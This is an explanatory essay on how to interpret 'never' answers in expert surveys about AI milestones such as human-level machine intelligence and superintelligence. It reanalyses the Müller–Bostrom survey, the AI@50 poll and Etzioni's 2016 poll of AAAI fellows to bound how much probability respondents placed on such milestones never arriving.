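# What experts mean when they answer "never" in surveys about AI milestones

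## How AI surveys ask for dates and what "never" can mean

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked AI specialists when they expect human-level machines to arrive. The computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues in the early 1970s, and larger surveys have followed. Most respondents give a year or a probability, but some answer "never", and readers have to decide what that answer means.

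In 2012 and 2013, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent an online survey to about 550 people, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The question about human-level AI came with a menu of years and a box marked "never". Someone writing up the results will probably count an expert who ticks that box among the people who think human-level AI will not happen. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, interpreted the answers to a similar survey this way. It drew one line for each expert and reported that a few believe the technology "will never be developed".

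That reading may be right, but an expert might also tick "never" because they find the question meaningless, want to complain about the survey, or have no idea and see no better box. Experts who tick it for these reasons have not made a forecast, so it matters how many of them there are.

### The milestone

In a milestone question, experts estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given year. The milestone can be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as doing all human work. Several surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for broad milestones, but they define it differently.

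Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as a machine intelligence that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because existing ones, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", might have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

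AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run a series of surveys of AI researchers, uses a much more demanding definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

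An expert could consistently expect the Müller–Bostrom milestone by 2040 and the AI Impacts milestone never. If machines could do four in five professions as well as an ordinary worker, but a human plumber were still cheaper than a robot one, only the first milestone would have been reached. The instructions also rule out some reasons for answering "never". Under the AI Impacts definition, an expert who thinks voters will forbid robot surgeons should still say when such surgeons will become possible. Respondents to both surveys are also supposed to assume that science continues without major disruption, so an expert who expects a war to end AI research should answer as if that war won't happen.

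### Three ways of asking for a date

In the simplest format, respondents choose one option from a list of date ranges and "never". At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants picked the earliest time at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The options were within 10 years, between 11 and 25 years, between 26 and 50 years, more than 50 years, and "Never". Ten years later, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni offered three date ranges and "Never" in a survey of his own, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Respondents in this format don't state how likely they think their answer is. Someone who is certain that the milestone will never arrive picks "never", and so does someone who thinks this 60% likely. Even a respondent who puts 40% on "never" and 20% on each of three date ranges might pick "never", because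 it is the most likely single option.

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents are given probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and state the year in which they expect each to be reached. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes the question "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and repeats it for 50% and 90%. Müller and Bostrom also used this format, with a menu of calendar years from 2012 to 5000. Their form had a separate "never" box for each probability, so an expert could give years for 10% and 50% and tick "never" only for 90%.

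The AI Impacts version has no such box. AI Impacts (2022) gave respondents blank fields marked "years", so anyone who wanted to answer "never" had to type it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found entries such as "never" and "infinity" and replaced them with 100,000,000 years before fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers. The exact size of that number made no difference to their analysis. They deleted other non-numerical answers unless the meaning was unambiguous, which means they took a typed "never" to be an unambiguous forecast.

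In the fixed-years format, respondents are given dates and supply a probability for each. AI Impacts asks "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", then repeats the question for 20 and 40 years. For other milestones the last date is 50 years ahead. The 40 began as a mistake, and later surveys kept it so that results would stay comparable. An expert who thinks HLMI will never exist can only enter low percentages, but an expert who expects it in the year 2300 should enter the same ones, and nothing on the form distinguishes the two.

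Rounding also makes answers harder to interpret. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that people who believe in a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction but feel they should enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. The same habit would turn a very small chance of HLMI within 40 years into 0%.

The Our World in Data chart is based on the 2022 questionnaire, which had blanks for years and percentages. Somebody inferred the belief that the website reports from typed words, remote dates or low percentages, since no expert on the chart ticked a box marked "never".

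None of these forms listed an answer such as "don't know" or "the question is unclear" for the HLMI question. Müller and Bostrom's form ended with a comment field limited to 250 words. AI Impacts showed an optional box for comments on the interpretation of the HLMI question to only a random subset of respondents, apparently about a tenth.

### Four meanings

The respondents in this part are invented.

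A considered "never" expresses a belief, held before the respondent saw the question, that the event will probably or certainly not happen. For example, a roboticist who has argued for years that machines will not nurse patients more cheaply than nurses do might type "never" beside 50% on the AI Impacts form. She would gladly bet on her answer at fair odds, which shows that she has a forecast. In practice, a bet on "never" could not pay out, because HLMI could always come the following year. A workable bet needs an end date, such as 2150, and then it tests only the belief that HLMI will not come before 2150. A considered "never" does not require certainty, so someone who thinks the odds are 60 to 40 against HLMI ever existing also holds one.

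A philosopher of mind gives the same answer because he thinks tasks have no natural boundaries and nobody could list "every task", so no machine could ever be shown to have completed the list. A "never" like his expresses disbelief in the concept, meaning that the respondent thinks the milestone describes nothing coherent or measurable. He would decline the roboticist's bet because the two sides could not agree on who had won. The test is whether a clearer definition would change his answer. If the survey named 500 jobs and set a pass mark for each, he may well answer 2045. The clearer definition must not make the milestone easier, because an easier milestone could change the roboticist's answer too.

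One expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, but was eventually persuaded to answer.

A protest answer expresses an objection to the question or the survey, not a view on what was asked. For example, a professor of machine learning might believe that the institute behind the survey spreads needless fear about AI, and tick "never" for all three probabilities to spoil the survey's averages. She understands the milestone well enough and has an estimate for it. If her own professional society sent her the same question, with the same definition, she would write 2060. The philosopher, by contrast, rejects the milestone whoever asks about it.

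Müller and Bostrom had reason to expect some answers of this kind. Their invitation urged people to take part "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That was a sensible way to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, but the form gave critics few places to object, including the comment field and a "never" box.

The fourth meaning is a refusal to guess. Someone who has no estimate, or thinks none can be given, may answer "never" or "don't know", or leave the question blank. For example, a database researcher who has hardly thought about HLMI might see a menu of almost three thousand years, find no reason to prefer one to another, and tick the "never" box beneath it. He would have ticked "don't know" if the survey had offered it. He doesn't object to the survey or its definition, and he would refuse to bet on either side.

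AI Impacts encourages such people to give an estimate. On the first page of its 2016 survey, it acknowledged that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses" anyway. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to the objection that even experts have no valid basis for predicting AI. Grace argues that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the database researcher still has no estimate and may simply put something down. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it, so few refusals to guess will show up as blanks.

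A person can also answer "never" for two reasons at once. An economist might think "every task" is poorly defined, and also that people will stay cheaper than machines at some kinds of work however it is defined. She answers "never" for the 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities. If the question listed specific jobs instead, she would change her 10% answer to 2070 and keep the other two. Her original answers partly reflected her objection to the concept and partly her considered view that the milestone would never be reached, so putting each answer into a single category would misclassify her.

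Nobody can ask anonymous respondents these test questions once a survey has closed. Before its survey, AI Impacts had trial respondents take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant, which is the closest thing it describes.

### Probability on never

A forecaster can also assign some probability to "never" instead of giving it as the whole answer. A graph can show this, with years along the bottom and, up the side, the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The curve can rise or stay flat, but it cannot fall, because a milestone reached by 2050 has also been reached by 2060. If the forecaster is sure that the milestone will arrive some day, the curve climbs towards 100%, and if the forecaster is less sure, it levels off lower down. The gap between that level and 100% is the probability on never, the share of the forecaster's probability assigned to no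 date at all. Some writers call it probability mass at infinity.

A recent survey provides numbers for such a curve. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters whether, and then when, there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

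If we treat these medians as one imaginary forecaster's views and multiply each probability by 80%, the curve passes through 20% in 2039, 40% in 2050, 60% in 2065 and 80% in 2100. The remaining 20% covers both never and every date after 2100. If the forecaster thinks a milestone missed by 2100 will never be reached, the curve stays flat after that and the whole 20% is probability on never. If the forecaster instead puts three-quarters of that 20% on later centuries, the curve eventually rises to 95% and the probability on never is 5%.

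If the forecaster with the flat curve filled in a Müller–Bostrom form about this milestone instead of HLMI, they would give a year before 2039 for 10% and a year in the late 2050s for 50%. Their curve does not reach 90%, so the accurate answer there would be "never". That answer is a real forecast, but it is not a considered never, because the forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving. If the expert from 2012 ticked "never" only in the 90% column, that expert may have been just as confident that human-level AI was coming.

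## The Müller–Bostrom survey and its "never" boxes

Of the 170 responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 (16.5%) had a tick in the "never" box under 90%, seven (4.1%) had one under 50%, and two (1.2%) had one under 10%. If the respondents filled in the form consistently, 21 of the 28 who ticked "never" under 90% thought human-level AI was at least as likely as not to arrive eventually, so 16.5% is not the share of experts who think it will never come.

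### The people who answered

Müller and Bostrom contacted four groups between late 2012 and May 2013 and sent two reminders, ten days apart.

| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
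| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. The AGI participants, who supplied 42% of the responses, wanted the field to make general intelligence its goal again.

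This mix affects the "never" figures, but readers can't calculate by how much because the chapter gives median years for each group and "never" ticks only for all four groups combined. If nobody in the AGI group ticked "never" at 90%, then 28 of the other 98 responses (29%) did. If the ticks were spread evenly, about 16.5% of responses in every group had one. More than two-thirds of the people invited did not fill in the form, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused in writing.

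Some people belonged to two of the groups. Müller and Bostrom sent them a single form and counted their answers once for each group, so both ticks at 10% could have come from one person.

### The question and the published averages

In Question 2, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. Under their definition, HLMI only has to match an ordinary worker in most professions. The form had a separate column for each probability, with a menu of years and a "never" box.

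The instruction to assume that science continues without "major negative disruption" means that "never" covers fewer cases than it seems to. An expert who overlooked the instruction, and who sees a 15% chance that nuclear war will end research before HLMI arrives, might tick "never" at the 90% level for that reason alone. The wording also leaves some cases unclear. For example, experts might disagree about whether a permanent worldwide ban on AI research is a major negative disruption.

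The menu's last year, 5000, has a smaller effect. Someone who expects HLMI in the year 6000 cannot select that date, so a "never" tick can also mean "after 5000". Probably very few respondents had such a date in mind.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, separately for each probability level. Their figures for 10% probability therefore describe at most 168 responses, those for 50% at most 163, and those for 90% at most 142. The median year for 90% was 2075, the middle answer among respondents who named a year. Leaving out the "never" answers either made this median earlier or did not change it.

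The chapter reports the "never" ticks in a small table below the averages, but its abstract does not mention them. In the abstract of their short 2014 version, Müller and Bostrom describe "an agreement among experts" that AI will probably reach human ability around 2040 to 2050. Later summaries also give only the dates. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reprints the medians and omits the ticks. It also lists the whole sample's medians (2022, 2040 and 2075) for the TOP100 group, for which the chapter gives 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* likewise cites only the median dates of earlier surveys, which range from 2035 to 2050, when it compares them with its own median of 2057.

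### What a tick commits a respondent to

Let *p* be a respondent's probability that HLMI will ever exist, assuming that science continues undisturbed. Their probability of "never" is then 1 − *p*, and their probability that HLMI will exist by a given year levels off at *p* for later years.

If *p* is 95%, the curve passes 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent can name a year for each. If *p* is 70%, the curve passes 10% and 50% but never reaches 90%, so the respondent names two years and ticks "never" for 90%. If *p* is 5%, the curve never reaches 10%, and the respondent ticks "never" for all three.

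A respondent who ticks "never" in a column therefore states that *p* is below the percentage at the top of that column. A tick at 90% means that *p* is below 90%, so the probability of "never" is above 10%. This is the right answer both for someone who thinks HLMI is impossible and for someone who gives it an 89% chance. A tick at 50% means that the probability of "never" is above 50%, and a tick at 10% means that it is above 90%.

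A respondent can be less than 90% sure that HLMI will ever exist without believing that anything in particular will prevent it. Some forecasters think nobody should be more than 85% sure of any claim about the distant future. A respondent who holds that view should tick "never" at 90%, and the tick would reflect only a general caution about forecasting.

### From ticks to an average

We can also use the ticks to estimate how much probability the whole group put on never. A consistent respondent who ticks the 10% box will also tick the 50% and 90% boxes, because a chance of HLMI below 10% is also below 50% and 90%. Likewise, one who ticks the 50% box will also tick the 90% box. If respondents were consistent, we can therefore sort the responses into four sets by subtraction. Two have all three ticks, 7 − 2 = 5 have ticks at 50% and 90% only, 28 − 7 = 21 have a tick at 90% only, and the remaining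 170 − 28 = 142 have none.

| Boxes ticked | Responses | Probability on never | Least the set can add | Most the set can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | over 90% | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% | 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 | 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 |
| None | 142 | at most 10% | 142 × 0 = 0 | 142 × 0.1 = 14.2 |
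| All | 170 | | 6.4 | 31.2 |

Dividing the totals by 170 gives the group's average probability that HLMI will never exist, which is between 3.8% (6.4 / 170) and 18.4% (31.2 / 170).

The range is wide mainly because the form had no column above 90%. Someone who names a year for 90% may be certain that HLMI will come, or may assign up to a 10% probability to never. This uncertainty about the 142 responses without a tick accounts for almost half of the upper limit. If all 142 respondents were certain that HLMI will come, the upper limit would fall to 10%. A fourth column, for 99%, would have narrowed the range considerably, but inviting more experts would not have narrowed it.

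The figure of 16.5% lies inside the range only by coincidence. It is the share of responses that put more than 10% on never, while the average depends on how much each response put on never. The median is easier to bound than the average. It was at most 10%, because 142 of the 170 responses put no more than that on never.

The sorting also shows that at most seven respondents (4.1%) held a considered never, the belief that HLMI will probably or certainly not happen. Only those seven ticked "never" at 50%, as that belief requires. The 21 respondents who ticked only the 90% box named a year by which they thought HLMI at least 50% likely. The true number may be lower than seven, because some of the seven may have been protesting, rejecting the concept or refusing to guess.

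### What the calculation assumes

The chapter gives only one total per column, so readers can't check whether everyone who ticked "never" at one probability also ticked it at the higher ones. Up to 37 responses could contain a tick, if no one ticked "never" more than once. Some respondents could have answered inconsistently. For example, an optimist who believed in 2012 that the chance of HLMI was already above 10% should have selected 2012, but might have ticked "never" at 10% to mean that the chance would never again be so low.

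The calculation also assumes that nobody left question 2 blank. Respondents probably could have, because the menus started empty and the only field with an asterisk, the usual mark of a compulsory field, was the anti-spam code. The published percentages don't rule out blanks, because Müller and Bostrom divided the ticks by all 170 responses, including any that skipped the question.
If they had left out even one response, 28 ticks out of 169 would have rounded to 16.6% instead of 16.5%.

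Suppose 20 people left the question blank. The other 150 would have assigned "never" an average probability between 4% and 19%, almost the same as before. But if the 20 skipped the question because they thought HLMI was impossible, counting them at 100% raises the upper limit for the whole group to 29%. Blanks therefore matter only if the people who left them had unusual views.

The third assumption is that respondents took the column headings literally. Someone in a hurry might have read the headings as levels of confidence and ticked "never" under 90% to say "I am 90% sure that it will never happen". The tick would then mean that they gave "never" a probability of at least 90%, whereas the literal reading requires only more than 10%. If all 21 respondents who ticked only that box meant this, the average would be between 14% and 25%. It seems unlikely that more than a few of them did, because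 a person who is 90% sure that HLMI will never happen has no year to enter under 50%, and would have had to leave that menu empty or contradict themselves.

### A mismatch with question 1

The survey contains one test of whether respondents answered literally. Question 1, just before the question about dates, asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and the last option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

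That option received 17.8%. Müller and Bostrom do not say how many people chose it, but the percentages for question 1 fit a total of 169 responses. The most popular option, cognitive science, received 47.9%, which matches 81 out of 169 but no whole number out of 170. With a total of 169, 17.8% is 30 responses.

If no method will ever contribute to HLMI, then HLMI will not be built and its probability is close to zero, so each of the 30 should have ticked "never" in all three columns. But only two responses had a tick at 10%, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%. So at least 28 of the 30 either named a year by which HLMI was 10% likely or left that column blank. At least 23 did the same at 50%, and at least two at 90%.

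A misreading could easily produce this pattern. The question asks which approaches might contribute the most, and someone who thinks HLMI will need a combination of them could take the last option to mean that no single method will be enough. They could then tick it and still name ordinary years without seeing a contradiction. It was also the only negative option. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke asks for a milder one, such as "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved". Experts with moderate doubts may have ticked the stronger statement because it was the closest available.

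The results by group support the idea that some respondents misread the "No method" option. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on question 1, except for whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). If ticking "No method" had meant disbelief, almost nobody at a conference on building general intelligence would have ticked it. Almost all 30 ticks would then have come from the other three groups, at a rate of nearly one in three, and a gap that large should have been significant. If the ticks were instead spread evenly, about 13 of the AGI participants chose the option, and it is hard to believe that so many of them thought their own subject hopeless.

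Müller and Bostrom looked for links between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, and found none that mattered. This suggests that people who ticked "No method" gave much the same years as everyone else, which fits reading their answer as "no single method" better than reading it as moderate doubt. The evidence is weak because "never" ticks are not dates and may have been left out of the comparison.

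Protest is a weaker explanation for the mismatch. An expert who ticked "No method" to show contempt for the survey could have shown it even better in the next question, which had three boxes marked "never". Protest would account for the mismatch only if these experts gave up on the form after question 1 and left the dates blank. At least 23 respondents, more than one in eight, would have had to leave the 50% date blank, and Müller and Bostrom mention nothing of the kind. If it did happen, the 4% to 18% range would be far too low, because the people most opposed to the idea would be missing from both the "never" ticks and the averages.

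A few of the 30 people who ticked "No method" may have done so carelessly. Respondents chose an average of 4.7 options each, and someone working quickly down the long list could have ticked the last one along with the rest. Probably not many did, because ticking both "artificial neural networks" and "No method" is a contradiction within a single question.

The table could also be wrong, and it contains at least one error. Bayesian nets, a way of reasoning with probabilities, are listed at 2.6%, but no number of people gives that figure, since four responses out of 169 would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. The decimal point may be misplaced, as 44 out of 169 is 26.0%. If the "No method" row had the opposite error, the correct count would be three people instead of 30, and three would agree well with the ticks in question 2. This is a guess, and nothing else in the table supports it.

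Misreading is the most likely of these explanations, because it requires no missing answers or second error and fits the even spread across the groups. If 20 or more experts ticked an option containing the word "ever" without meaning it literally, a few of the 28 "never" ticks at 90% may not be literal either. The smaller counts are even less reliable, since discounting one mistaken tick would halve the number at 10%.

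Anyone with the raw data could settle most of this in a few minutes by looking up what the 30 respondents entered under question 2, counting the blanks, and checking whether the ticks nest. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their chapter that they were providing the anonymised data on the PT-AI conferences' website. Their *Questionnaire* (2014), a version of the form for the general public, still directed readers there for the experts' results. In late 2026, the site's results page had a reference to the 2016 chapter but no data.

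### Two questions for people who had just said "never"

In Questions 3 and 4, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". In Question 3, they asked how likely machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" was to exist within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. In Question 4, they asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run.

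The assumption should have caused no difficulty for most of the people who ticked "never". Someone who gives HLMI a 70% chance ticks the box at 90%, and then only has to think about the 70% of cases in which it arrives. The assumption becomes a problem as *p* approaches zero. The probability of superintelligence given HLMI is the probability of both divided by the probability of HLMI. For an expert who considers HLMI impossible, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

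Such an expert can still try to imagine having been wrong, but their answer then depends on how they were wrong. Machines might surpass people within months if one easy discovery had made HLMI possible overnight, but the next step might take centuries if HLMI had itself taken three centuries of slow engineering. The form did not specify which case to imagine. An expert who rejects the concept has a harder time answering, because they cannot assume that something exists when they think nobody has coherently described it.

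These respondents could leave question 3 blank or select 0%. At least one thought that 0% followed naturally from "never". In the comments that PT-AI published, the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop objects that the definition of HLMI forces this pair of answers. Under question 3's assumption that HLMI arrives, 0% means that superintelligence would not follow. The survey therefore recorded a different opinion for anyone who selected 0% to mean that HLMI will not arrive.

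The effect on the published results is probably small. The mean answer for 30 years was 62%. If everyone answered, and all seven people who ticked "never" at 50% entered zero, the mean for the others was 65%. The effect would be large only if all 28 people who ticked "never" at 90% had entered zero, which would put the mean for the others at 74%, but most of those 28 thought HLMI at least as likely as not and so had no reason to enter zero.

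Question 4 required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the form showed the total in red until it reached 100%. Someone who thought HLMI would never exist had to skip the question or put the points somewhere, and "more or less neutral" was the obvious place. The sceptical PT-AI group gave the neutral outcome 23%, compared with 12% from the AGI group. But sceptics may expect HLMI to matter less, and the EETN and TOP100 groups also gave the neutral outcome about 20%. Even if the seven most doubtful respondents all put 100% on neutral, leaving them out would raise the average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome only from 31% to 32%.

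## Polls that asked for a single choice

Müller and Bostrom's form had a "never" box under each of three stated percentages, so ticking one meant that the respondent put the probability of HLMI ever existing below that percentage. Other pollsters have let respondents choose only one answer to the whole question, with no percentage attached.

### What one tick can show

If respondents choose the option they think most likely, and there are four options, they may give their choice a probability barely above 25%. The table shows three invented respondents answering the question Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers in 2016 about when superintelligence will arrive.

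| Respondent | Next 10 years | 10–25 years | More than 25 years | Never | Box ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% | Never |
| Linguist | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% | Never |
| Statistician | 9% | 24% | 35% | 32% | More than 25 years |

The linguist and the chip designer both tick "never". The linguist is almost certain that superintelligence will never come, while the chip designer gives it a 72% chance of coming, and a 46% chance of coming within 25 years. On a form like Müller and Bostrom's, the linguist would tick "never" in all three columns and the chip designer only in the 90% column. The statistician gives "never" a higher probability than the chip designer does, yet anyone counting ticks will place him among the people who expect superintelligence.

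The chip designer's tick also depends on how the question is worded and how she reads it, so the same beliefs can lead to three different answers. These polls came with no known instruction to pick the likeliest option, so she might instead look for the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not. Her probabilities, added from the left, come to 22%, 46% and then 72%. They pass 50% in the third box, so she ticks "more than 25 years". People who read the question this way tick "never" only if they put more than 50% on it, which makes their tick a considered never. If the pollster asks for the earliest date, as the organisers of the Dartmouth poll did, she may give the earliest date she finds realistic and tick "next 10 years".

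Few people who tick "never" will give it a probability as close to 25% as the chip designer does. Hers is that low only because she spreads her probability almost evenly across the four answers, with more than a fifth of it on the next ten years. Someone who gives the two earliest ranges 10% between them has 90% left for the other two answers, so they would pick "never" only if they gave it more than 45%. The pollster can lower that threshold without rewording "never". If Etzioni had split "more than 25 years" into three shorter ranges, the same person would have divided the 90% among four answers and could have picked "never" at 23%.

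### One audience, three questions

According to Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), AI@50 took place on 13–15 July 2006. It marked fifty years since the Dartmouth summer project that launched the field. Participants, including Müller, answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the twelve questions from the first day.

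| Milestone | Answers | "Never" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 | 50 | 41% |
| We understand the brain's basic operations (its mental steps) well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought | 89 | 19 | 21% |
| We understand the brain's architecture (how it organises control) well enough to create such a simulation | 110 | 15 | 14% |

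The voters were a mixed group. Müller and Bostrom mention many prominent researchers, including all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. In the conference programme, Dartmouth College's *AI@50* (2006), the director James Moor writes that sponsors' money had allowed him to invite twenty-five young postdoctoral researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser has said that many of the voters were probably college students, not experts. The 41% is therefore a poor measure of expert opinion, but the three questions can still be compared because much the same people answered all of them.

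The comparison between intelligence and architecture is the most informative, because both questions had the same five options. Thirteen fewer people answered the one about architecture. Even if all thirteen had ticked "never", the share would have been only 23% (28 out of 123), far below the 41% for intelligence. Assuming that everyone who voted on architecture had also voted on intelligence, at most 13 of the 50 people who ticked "never" for intelligence skipped the architecture question, and at most 15 ticked "never" again. At least 22 therefore thought that we will some day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but that machines will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

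Those 22 people were not necessarily contradicting themselves. Thought may be only one part of intelligence, and people may never build everything they understand well enough to build. The word "every" also sets a very high standard. If intelligence had twenty aspects, and someone gave machines an independent 95% chance of eventually mastering each one, the chance of mastering all twenty would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. This person would have good reason to tick "never" despite being optimistic about each aspect. The independence is unrealistic, because machines that had mastered nineteen aspects would probably manage the twentieth, but the word "every" will still make some people more likely to tick "never". Muehlhauser also suggested that some voters may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. Anyone who did, and who thinks machines cannot be conscious, would tick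 "never" however capable they expected machines to become.

The question on intelligence also closely follows the wording of the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which Moor quotes. In it, the field's founders conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They were writing about what is possible in principle, so part of the audience may have voted on whether the conjecture was true rather than on when machines would achieve this.

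We can't conclude much from the 21% for basic operations, because 34 fewer people answered that question than the one about intelligence. If all 34 had answered "never", the share would have been 43% (53 of 123), and the difference from the intelligence question would have vanished. If all 34 had chosen other answers, the share would have been 15%. The question about basic operations also let voters choose "today", if they thought we already understand enough, and its latest date was "100 years or more" instead of "more than 50 years".

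We also don't know why those people didn't vote. They can't all have left the hall for good, because at least 21 people who voted on architecture had not voted on basic operations. Some may have arrived late or pressed a button that failed to register. Others may have thought that a brain has no "mental steps" to understand and skipped the question because no answer expressed that view, so the low turnout may hide disbelief in the concept.

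The share answering "never" can almost triple, from 14% to 41%, within a day and among more or less the same audience. General pessimism about AI can't explain the change, since the voters were equally pessimistic when they answered each question. But the milestones differ, and the poll can't distinguish people who thought one was harder from people who reacted to a phrase. That would require an experiment that randomly varies the wording.

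### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, ran his poll in March 2016. According to AI Impacts, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey at his request to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty of them (41%) answered its single question, about when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Following Bostrom's book on the subject, Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and dealing with people.

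| Option | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

If the fellows ticked the option they thought most likely, each of the 20 who chose "never" gave it a probability of 25% to 100%, and each of the other 60 gave it 0% to 50%. The group's average probability for "never" could then be anywhere from 6% (20 × 0.25 / 80) to 62.5% ((20 + 60 × 0.5) / 80). A similar calculation for Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a much narrower range, 4% to 18%, because their respondents ticked boxes under stated percentages.

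The lower end is implausible here. Only six fellows chose a date within 25 years, and none chose the next ten, so probably few of the others gave the early boxes much weight. If so, most of those who ticked "never" must have given it a probability close to one half or higher. If the 20 were forecasting at all, most of them probably held the considered view that the milestone would never be reached, or something near that view.

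Some fellows may have answered in protest at Bostrom, whom Etzioni named in the question. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces an anonymous fellow's comment that is about Bostrom and not about superintelligence. The fellow calls him "a professional scare monger" whose institute exists to find threats to humanity, and is tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. Someone that annoyed could easily give a protest answer, but nobody has published which answer this fellow chose.

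Another fellow wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Brown also quotes this comment in *A.I. Experts*. The fellow had presumably ticked "more than 25 years", which covered every date from 2041 onward, and wanted to make clear that this meant neither the 2040s nor "never". Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, an article based on an interview with Etzioni, reports that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could, but doesn't say which box they ticked instead. If some of them ticked "never", they were forecasting that superintelligence would arrive at a date too distant to think about.

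In a third comment, the writer gave as reasons for doubt that AI researchers are "competing with millions of years' evolution of the human brain" and that programs built for a single purpose don't add up to general ability. This argument about difficulty could equally support "never" or a date centuries away.

The 25% figure for "never" covers only the fellows who replied, and 113 of the 193 did not. If none of those 113 would have ticked "never", the share among all fellows would be 10%, and if all of them would have, it would be 69%. Both extremes are unlikely.

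The difference between this 25% and the 41% from Dartmouth also doesn't show that experts became less sceptical between 2006 and 2016. Etzioni asked senior researchers about superintelligence, while the Dartmouth organisers asked an audience that included many students about simulating human intelligence. The Dartmouth audience's answers to two questions on the same day differed by more than the 16 points between the two polls.

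### "Beyond the foreseeable horizon" or "inevitable"

*MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article about the poll on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the 25% who had ticked "never" to the 67.5% who had ticked "more than 25 years", and presented the total of 92.5% as experts who thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide for people reading Bostrom's book together, combines options from the Dartmouth poll in the same way, giving a single figure of 82% for "more than 50 years" or "never". Each of those options received 50 of the 123 responses, which makes 81% together.

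The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates, not threats, and had then supplied the premise that anything more than 25 years away is too distant to worry about. They compared his reasoning to dismissing climate change because its worst effects are decades off. Russell himself was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom, whom Etzioni's article was meant to rebut, also thought that the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival.

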